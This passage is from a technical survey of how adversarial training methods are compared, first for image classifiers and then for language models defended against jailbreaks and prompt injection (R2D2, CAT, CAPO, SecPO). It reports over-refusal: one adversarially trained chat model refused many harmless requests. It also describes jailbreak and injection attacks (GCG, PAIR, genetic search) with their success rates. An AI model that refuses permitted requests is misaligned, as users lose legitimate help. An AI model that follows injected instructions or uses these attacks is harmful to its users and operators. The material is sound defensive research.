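Identical settings can make a good method look bad. NuAT ranks second in the FastAT Benchmark on CIFAR-10 but falls to 14.41% on CIFAR-100. Like Pan's single-step method, it penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and perturbed images. Pan's method reached only 11.20% on CIFAR-100, in a single run, with the penalty weight of 4.0 that had worked on CIFAR-10. It reached 27.15% with a weight of 1.25 and a second penalty adjusted to match. NuAT's low rank on CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect an unsuitable penalty weight more than a flaw in the idea.

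Tuning every method separately avoids this problem and shows what each can do when used by someone who knows it well. The comparison then also has to include the computing time spent on tuning. Pan's tables list 32 training runs on CIFAR-100, and only four produced the final result. At the 1.05 hours Pan gives for one run, all 32 would take about 34 hours, as long as 17 runs of PGD training.

The method beat PGD training only after Pan searched for better settings. An early setting averaged 26.10%, 0.80 points below averaged PGD training, and the final setting is 0.25 points above it. Pan took the PGD figure from the benchmark, so the baseline had no comparable search. Pan also reports the search results as AutoAttack scores. If Pan used scores on the test images to choose the setting, the final result is slightly too high.

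#### Tuning on unfamiliar data

Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning. A fast method is supposed to reduce the computation needed for robust training, but if it needs a long search for settings on each new dataset, a developer might as well use PGD training. They therefore kept the settings of their own method, SORA, fixed across six datasets and several networks. For the other methods, they started from the published settings and allowed some adjustments. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent on two sets of medical images.

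| Dataset and network | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 1.90 | 35.54 | 40.84 | 50.70 |
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | 9.15 | 38.94 | 42.36 | 48.41 |
| PathMNIST, WideResNet-28 | 8.77 | 31.73 | 38.68 | 49.47 |
| PathMNIST, SENet-18 | 18.98 | 34.76 | 43.50 | 46.98 |
| TissueMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 48.15 | 47.06 | 46.75 | 48.56 |

The PathMNIST results support the argument. With its default settings, N-FGSM does well on CIFAR-10 but loses almost all its robustness on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the competing methods, but found either none that worked on PathMNIST or ones that performed much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

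However, they had also used PathMNIST to calibrate two of SORA's three settings. They did not tune any method further for TissueMNIST, so it is a fairer test of whether a method transfers to new data. N-FGSM was slightly more robust than SORA on all four networks there. The budget on TissueMNIST was only 3/255, which makes a single attack step more accurate, so the dataset may be easier for N-FGSM. Together, the two datasets show that N-FGSM's defaults can fail badly, but they are weaker evidence that SORA never needs tuning.

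Multi-step methods can need tuning too. On PathMNIST, TRADES reached 48.28% with PreActResNet-18. With ResNet-18 and SENet-18, it scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, as a network would if it always predicted the same class. PGD-2 and PGD-10 did not fail this way.

A simple calculation shows when tuning cancels the saving. If one run of a fast method costs $c_f$, one run of PGD training costs $c_P$, and PGD training needs no search, the fast method saves computation only while its total number of runs $n$ satisfies

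$$n<\frac{c_P}{c_f}.$$

With the benchmark's CIFAR-10 times, the limit is 2.7 runs for LIET and 3.6 for N-FGSM, so a third run of LIET or a fourth run of N-FGSM would use up the saving. A developer who retrains the model often can spread the time spent on one search over many later runs. A developer who also has to tune PGD training should add those tuning runs to PGD's total time.

### Any training, one evaluation

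RobustBench keeps only the threat model and the evaluation the same for all entries. Participants may use any network, train for any length of time and add any amount of data, and AutoAttack measures the result. The main restrictions are on models that AutoAttack can't test reliably, such as those with random components. Under these restrictions, Stalder and colleagues' model wouldn't qualify for an ordinary entry, although it ranks second by AutoAttack accuracy in their paper.

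An open competition makes sense because attackers don't care how a model was trained. Someone who wants the most robust classifier available needs to know which finished model is best, whatever ideas and resources went into it. An open competition also rewards better network designs and training data, which can't affect the results when both are fixed.

Comparing methods that differ in several ways gives little information about any single ingredient, including the number of attack steps. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model is 23.2 points more robust than averaged PGD training in the FastAT Benchmark, but it also uses a much larger network, 100 times as many training epochs and 500 million synthetic images. Some of Stalder and colleagues' runs without preprocessing show how such differences add up.

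| Network | Epochs | Synthetic images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 400 | 1 million | 58.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 1 million | 61.60% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 20 million | 64.40% |

The wider network added 3.3 points, and the longer training with more images added 2.8. Each gain is about as large as the benefit of nine extra attack steps on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao also raise the concern that images in very large synthetic datasets may resemble the test images so closely that the measured robustness is too high.

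### Copied and retrained baselines

Under any of these rules, researchers can either retrain the baseline or copy a published number. Copying saves computation, but the published number may come from different settings, including a different number of attack steps.

When Wang and colleagues tested dynamic adversarial training, they trained the baseline themselves on the small network but copied the baseline of Mądry and colleagues for the wide one. Dynamic training's lead under PGD-20 was half a point larger on the wide network. The copied recipe uses seven attack steps, while dynamic training uses up to ten. The recipes also differ in learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, according to the survey by Pang and colleagues. Without a retrained baseline on the wide network, we can't tell whether the extra half-point comes from any of these differences or from the network itself.

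The mismatch matters more when the lead is small. Pan copied all baselines from the FastAT Benchmark, which doesn't list the number of attack steps used in its PGD training. The training times suggest about seven. Gowal and colleagues found that going from eight steps to ten added 0.75 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A gain half as large on CIFAR-100 would reverse Pan's lead of 0.25 points over averaged PGD training.

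Retraining can introduce its own errors. Stalder and colleagues retrained earlier defences with the published hyperparameters, but the results fell slightly short of the published ones, and they couldn't find the cause. For their largest network, they copied the published baseline result because training took so much compute. Under the attack with averaged gradients, preprocessing gained 6.5 points over a retrained WideResNet-28-10 but only 1.59 points over the copied WideResNet-82-12. Part of the decline they report may come from the stronger copied baseline and the smaller amount of synthetic data rather than from the size of the network.

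A good check is to retrain the baseline and report its result beside the published one. If the two agree, the new code is probably sound. If they differ, readers can see how much of the claimed gain depends on which result is used.

### One comparison under all four rules

LIET's CIFAR-10 result leads to a different conclusion under each rule. All the figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

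| Rule | LIET | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 49.99% | N-FGSM, also one step: 47.77% | +2.22 |
| Equal time | 49.99% | FGSM-PGI, within 2% of LIET's time: 49.89% | +0.10 |
| Best setting, with cost | 49.99% in 2,605 s | PGD with weight averaging: 50.49% in 7,027 s | −0.50 |
| Evaluation only | 49.99% | Bartoldson and colleagues: 73.71% | −23.72 |

When the number of attack steps is equal, LIET's additions to single-step training raise its score about two points above N-FGSM's, but they also lengthen training by a third. When training time is equal, its lead over FGSM-PGI is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Comparing LIET with PGD training at equal compute would require the missing 37-epoch run.

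The third row supports using LIET to save training time, since it takes 63% less time to train and is only half a point less robust. That conclusion is provisional because the benchmark didn't tune each method separately and doesn't report how many runs were used to choose LIET's settings. LIET is far behind in the last row, but mostly because of resources that it could also use.

Readers can redo such a comparison under a different rule only if the paper reports enough detail:

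- For the training attack, the number of steps, step size, starting point, perturbation budget, loss and any stopping rule.
- For the computation, the forward and backward passes per weight update, the number of epochs, the total training time, the hardware and the peak memory.
- For the recipe, the network, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, weight decay, label smoothing, data augmentation and normalisation mode during the attack.
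- The amount and source of any additional or synthetic data, with the cost of generating it.
- Which methods use weight averaging, with what decay rate, and whether the scores belong to the averaged weights.
- The images and the attack used to choose the checkpoint.
- The number of tuning runs for the new method and for each baseline, and the dataset and score that guided them.
- The exact evaluation attack, the number of test images and the treatment of any randomness in the model.
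- The result for every seed, including collapsed runs.
- Whether each baseline number is copied or retrained, and the number of attack steps behind it.

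## Step counts in adversarial training of language models

Comparing defences at an equal number of attack steps makes sense only if a step is the same operation in each. For image classifiers it usually is, since nearly every training attack computes a gradient and shifts pixel values. But developers of language models use several kinds of training attack, and a single step can take from two passes through the model to more than five hundred.

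A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, then processes the embeddings in a stack of layers, producing intermediate results called hidden activations. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change one slightly, as they could a pixel value. An attacker can change embeddings and activations by any amount, but only with access to the model's internals, and real attackers usually supply text.

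Most attacks on these models are meant to produce a particular response. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the model gives a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or website so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

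### What counts as a step

R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) searches over tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods, CAT and CAPO, that perturb token embeddings instead. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden activations. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to reword the attack.

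| Method | What one step or round does | Use of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Computes a gradient, tests 512 candidate token changes and keeps the best | 513 forward passes, 1 backward pass |
| CAT and CAPO | Computes a gradient and shifts the token embeddings | 1 forward pass, 1 backward pass |
| Latent adversarial training | Computes a gradient and shifts the activations at one layer | 1 forward pass, 1 partial backward pass |
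| SecPO | Proposes eight wordings, collects the model's responses and scores them | 8 complete responses, no backward pass |

Five steps of R2D2's attack take 2,570 passes, while ten steps of CAT's attack take 20. SecPO's attack tries 240 prompts for each training example but computes no gradient, so it has no steps by the definition used for image models. Chen and colleagues also list a fixed attack template as having one step, although it involves no search.

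The perturbation budgets are no easier to compare. R2D2 allows any tokens in a suffix of limited length, while CAT limits how far each token's embedding can move:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every token } i .$$

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against text-based attacks. For a simplified transformer that learns linear regression, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack, and this bound falls as the embedding budget ε grows. The proof assumes that training finds the worst perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't establish how many steps an attack needs to come close to that perturbation.

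### One training iteration

Xhonneux and colleagues describe R2D2 as training on batches of 256 examples, 224 of them ordinary conversations and 32 harmful requests. Each iteration has three parts.

1. For each harmful request, take five steps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely.
2. Hold the suffixes fixed and compute a loss that rewards refusing and penalises the harmful answer.
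3. Add the loss on the ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything, and update the weights.

To save computation, R2D2 renews its attacks only after every *k* iterations. With $\hat x$ for the request plus its suffix, $y^+$ for the refusal and $y^-$ for the harmful answer, Fu and Wang write the loss on a harmful request as

$$-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid\hat x)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y^-\mid\hat x)\big).$$

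CAT keeps this structure but replaces the token search with ten steps on the embeddings of the request. Each step raises the probability of the harmful answer:

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta^{(t)})\big).$$

The attack therefore optimises towards one specific wrong answer, whereas PGD training on images usually maximises the loss on the correct label. The refusal is always the same sentence, and seven in eight training examples are ordinary conversations. CAT also penalises the harmful answer through $\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)$ instead of R2D2's second term. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's term in their own method, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. Comparing R2D2 with CAT thus means comparing different losses as well as different attacks.

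CAPO uses no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with a frozen copy from before training, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and minimises

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^-\mid x)} .$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model prefers the refusal than the original did. The loss pulls $h$ towards a fixed target instead of raising it without limit, which helps keep the model from refusing every request. The frozen copy always receives the unperturbed request, because giving it the perturbed one made training unstable in an earlier version of the method.

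Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it on language models that classify text, for example as spam or not. Each training iteration runs the text through the model up to a chosen layer and adds a random perturbation to the activations of the last 20 tokens. Eight PGD steps of length ε/5 then increase the classification loss, and each step is followed by a projection back to the perturbation budget. The weight update uses the sum of the clean loss and the loss on the perturbed activations.

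### Where the factor of 299 comes from

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. The first and last rows of the table are their figures, and the rows between come from the description of how they counted.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes per attack | 2,565 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Attacked examples per batch | 32 of 256 | 8 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
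| Training iterations | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Attacked examples in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

Multiplying R2D2's passes per attack by its batch size and number of iterations gives 1.3 billion, eight times the reported total. The reason is that training attacks only the harmful requests. With $I$ iterations, $u$ ordinary and $a$ attacked examples per batch, $K$ attack steps and $c$ passes per step, the reported totals follow from

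$$I\,(2u+4a+aKc).$$

Each ordinary example needs one forward and one backward pass for the weight update. Each attacked example needs two of each, one pair for the refusal and one for the harmful answer. The value of $c$ is 514 for R2D2 and 2 for the other methods. CAT's total matches if $u$ is 54, although a batch of 64 with 8 attacked examples leaves 56 ordinary ones, which would raise the total by about 1%.

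R2D2's total number of passes is 299 times CAPO's and 708 times CAT's. These ratios reflect both the difference between the attacks and the larger number of attacked examples R2D2 trained on. Per attacked example, including the weight update, R2D2 needs 2,588 passes and CAPO needs 24, a factor of 108. The remaining factor of 2.8 between them comes from R2D2's longer run.

R2D2's total is probably too high as well, because it includes a new attack in every iteration, but R2D2 renews its attacks less often. CAPO's total, by contrast, leaves out the passes through the frozen copy. Those would add at most 8%, and developers could compute them once and store the results.

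On one A100 GPU, a weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either CAT or CAPO. At these speeds, R2D2's 2,000 iterations would take 36 days, CAT's run 42 minutes and CAPO's 19 minutes. CAPO therefore takes less time than CAT, although it needs more than twice as many passes.

The computation needed for adversarial training depends on how often the attack runs as well as how many passes it takes. Another version of R2D2, tested by He and colleagues, attacks 200 examples at a time, stores the results and reuses them over many weight updates. Averaged over the training examples, it used 20 times as much computation as CAT on Llama-3.1-8B and four to five times as much on two smaller models. The claim that R2D2 needs 299 times as much computation therefore applies only to one implementation and one pair of training runs.

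### The attack's share of latent training

He and colleagues estimate that an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. Their estimate counts floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2NT$ operations. A backward pass that computes only the gradient of the activations takes another $2NT$ if it runs through every layer, but the attack can stop at the layer it perturbs. If ρ is the fraction of layers above that one, the total for $K$ steps is

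$$C=\underbrace{2K(1+\rho)NT}_{\text{attack}}+\underbrace{14NT}_{\text{everything else}} .$$

The second term contains three forward passes and the two backward passes for the weight update. Dividing the attack by the total gives its share:

$$\frac{K(1+\rho)}{K(1+\rho)+7} .$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and the attack perturbs layer 4, so ρ is 27/32 and the attack's share of the computation is 68%. For the other two models in the study, the share is 67%. Using one attack step instead of eight on Llama would reduce the share to 21% and the total computation by 59%. Under the K + 1 count for image models, the saving would be 78%. Extra steps make up less of the total here because the backward pass stops early and every weight update also trains on the clean text.

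How much fewer steps reduce training time also depends on how much of the batch is attacked. Xhonneux and colleagues write that ten steps increase training time by an order of magnitude. By their count, going from ten steps to one would cut CAPO's passes by three quarters but CAT's by only 48%, because nearly half of CAT's passes are for the ordinary conversations and the weight update.

Developers can also reduce the computation each step requires, but the steps may then become weaker. He et al. run the attack on a copy of the model with some neurons removed and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. Removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of Pythia-1.4B cut training computation by about 20% but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised the success rate to 89%. All three models were trained against eight attack steps.

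### One step against ten in CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues ran the most direct test of step count in embedding attacks, a small experiment on Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They trained it with CAPO using one or ten attack steps, and also without any attack. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GCG success rate |
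|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 41.5 | 70.0 |
| Same loss, no attack | 38.8 | 52.2 | 67.5 |
| CAPO, 1 step | 36.4 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| CAPO, 10 steps | 37.5 | 37.1 | 17.5 |

Training without an attack barely changes robustness, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the first attack step. On 40 test prompts, GCG succeeded three times against the one-step model and seven times against the ten-step model, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ten-step model did slightly better on both knowledge tests.

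The experiment changed the step size along with the number of steps, from 0.001 in the ten-step attack to the full budget ε in the one-step attack. It covers one model, one evaluation attack and one training run per setting. It shows that, in this case, a single step was enough to protect the model against a much longer token search. It can't rule out a difference of ten percentage points between the two settings in either direction.

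Researchers might be able to use the embedding attack itself to measure robustness with less compute. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. However, the p-value they report, 0.0075, is what such a correlation would give for four models, which is too few to show that the relation holds for other kinds of training.

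### Five steps against ten in the SecPO study

Chen and colleagues varied the number of attack steps used in training a defence against prompt injection. They started from a method that trains Llama-3.1-8B on fixed injections with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that teaches a model to prefer one response over another. They inserted ten trainable embeddings into each injection, and the attack adjusted these for five or ten steps before each weight update. They tried three positions for the embeddings.

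| Training attack | Steps | Injection success rate | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text only | none | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Embeddings in random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Embeddings in random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
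| Embeddings at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

At every position, ten steps lowered both the success rate of injections and the two test scores. The trade-off was worst between sentences, where the success rate fell by 1.1 percentage points and the MMLU-Pro score by 19.3. Training on fixed text gave the lowest success rate and scored at least as high as all six settings on both tests.

The cause may be the size of the perturbation more than the number of steps. Chen and colleagues state no limit on how far the embeddings may move. Their optimiser, AdamW, changes each number in an embedding by roughly the learning rate at every step, so ten steps can move the embedding about twice as far as five. In image experiments with a fixed limit, extra steps search the same region more thoroughly. Here they probably enlarge the region as well, and the image studies had already found that training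 with a larger limit lowers clean accuracy.

The evaluation used only fixed injection templates, which are a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. The next table shows this with other results from the same study, the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The genetic attack evolves up to 800 wordings per task, and PISmith trains an attacking model and gives it ten tries.

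| Training | Fixed templates | Genetic attack | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed injections | 1.8% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| DPO on reworded injections | 2.3% | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| SecPO loss on reworded injections | 1.4% | 12.3% | 7.0% |

The first two rows differ only in the strength of the training attack. The stronger attack made the model slightly worse against fixed templates but improved it threefold to fourfold against adaptive attacks. A drop from 3.3% to 2.2% under fixed templates is therefore weak evidence about whether ten embedding steps protect better than five.

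The reworded injections come from a search that runs eight attempts in parallel for 30 rounds. Each attempt requires a response from the model in training, and a judge model scores how far the response follows the injection. For 19,157 training examples, this takes about 4.6 million responses. Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, not counting the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight GPUs. The genetic attack succeeded against it 13.3% of the time, close to the rate for the smaller model. This second run generated no new attacks, so the number of search rounds used to produce the data does not measure the run's compute.

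The study supports using a strong search instead of a fixed template, but it doesn't compare different numbers of rounds, so 30 might be more or fewer than the defence needs.

### A one-step collapse in toxicity classifiers

Single-step training can also fail on text. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxic comments. They used FGM for adversarial training, a one-step attack on the embeddings that is closely related to FGSM. On Jigsaw, a set of human-written comments, BERT's accuracy on attacked texts fell from 42.7% after the third epoch to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% to 12.4% between the first and second. Clean accuracy stayed above 93%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements, neither model collapsed in ten epochs.

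The drop resembles catastrophic overfitting in image models, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include multi-step training for comparison or record accuracy under the one-step training attack, which should stay high during such a collapse. The paper attributes the drop to the Jigsaw classifiers' heavy dependence on single attention heads, which pass information between tokens. That dependence might explain the difference between the datasets, but it doesn't show that more attack steps would have helped.

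The robustness score may also be misleading. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 503 texts for BERT and 242 for RoBERTa, a tenth of the texts that had fooled each original classifier. If those were the test sets, the trained models were tested on saved attacks against an older model instead of new attacks against themselves. At least 88% of BERT's saved attacks came from comments that weren't toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score about 90% on them, and 92% on the clean test set. Part of the sudden change could therefore be a shift in how readily the model flags comments.

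### Equal usefulness and equal refusals

The same problem is more serious for chat models, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Clean accuracy is enough to identify a useless image classifier, but no single number does this for a language model, so a fair comparison has to check knowledge, conversation quality and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

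Xhonneux and colleagues show that a common test can miss excessive refusals. Chat models normally receive requests in a template that marks the user's turn, but researchers usually run benchmarks such as MMLU without it. An R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr-7B, a related chat model without adversarial training. With the template, it answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests, such as one for a story. These requests were phrased as commands, like the harmful prompts used in training, and the model did answer requests that were worded politely.

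CAT on Zephyr-7B answered nearly all of the 40 requests. On 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat template, the CAT model refused 217, the R2D2 model refused 308, and Zephyr-7B itself refused none. CAT's advantage over R2D2 is much smaller on these questions than on requests worded like the training data.

Usefulness and robustness depend on settings other than the step count. A developer can make a model more helpful by raising the weight on ordinary conversations or shrinking the budget, but this usually makes it somewhat less robust. In the SecPO step test, the position of the embeddings mattered about as much as the number of steps. Five steps with embeddings between sentences beat ten steps with embeddings in random gaps on all three measures in the table.

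Researchers could isolate the effect of extra steps by training several models at each step count with different loss weights, then comparing attack success rates among models that are equally useful and refuse harmless requests equally often. The SecPO test has only one model per setting, so it can't show whether a five-step model could reach an attack success rate of 2.2% while losing less knowledge.

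### Equal evaluation effort

The choice of evaluation attack can reverse a ranking. GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model, which was trained on GCG suffixes, but succeeded in 5% of attacks against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT. Under PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites the prompt, the success rate was 10% for CAT and either 40% or 60% for R2D2 (Xhonneux and colleagues give the first figure in the text and the second in a table). Phrasing the harmful requests politely, without any search, succeeded against R2D2 in 12.5% of cases. CAT does not always generalise well either. On Mistral-7B it cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%.

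The ranking of defences can also depend on the task. On film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, He and colleagues measured GCG success rates of 14% after latent training and 19% after R2D2. On a password task with very short inputs, the rates were 88% after latent training and 4% after R2D2. A ten-token suffix is nearly as long as those inputs, so training on small activation perturbations may not prepare a model well for it. The evaluation was fairly weak for R2D2, because it used ten GCG steps and R2D2's training attack used at least 11. The baselines also differ in other ways, since latent training used eight steps and updated all the weights, while CAT used ten steps and updated less than 1% of them.

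Evaluators also have to give each model the same number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed on about 1% of tasks with ten attempts and on 55% with 800. Real attackers can use failed attempts to choose better ones, so the rate can rise faster than that. Comparing a success rate after ten attempts with one after 800 is as hard as comparing accuracy under PGD-10 with accuracy under AutoAttack.

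Reporting the effort behind each successful attack adds information that the success rate does not include. In tests of Qwen3.6-27B as an agent that uses tools, Chen and colleagues found that successful genetic attacks took an average of 109 queries against the older defence and 227 against SecPO. The average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

Comparisons also need to use the same rule for counting successful attacks. One benchmark in the SecPO study looks for a particular word in the response, and it can count a success when that word only appears inside a longer one. A manual check of 1,024 responses found that the rule had wrongly counted 67 (6.5%) as successful attacks. This error is larger than the difference in results between any two step counts in the SecPO test.
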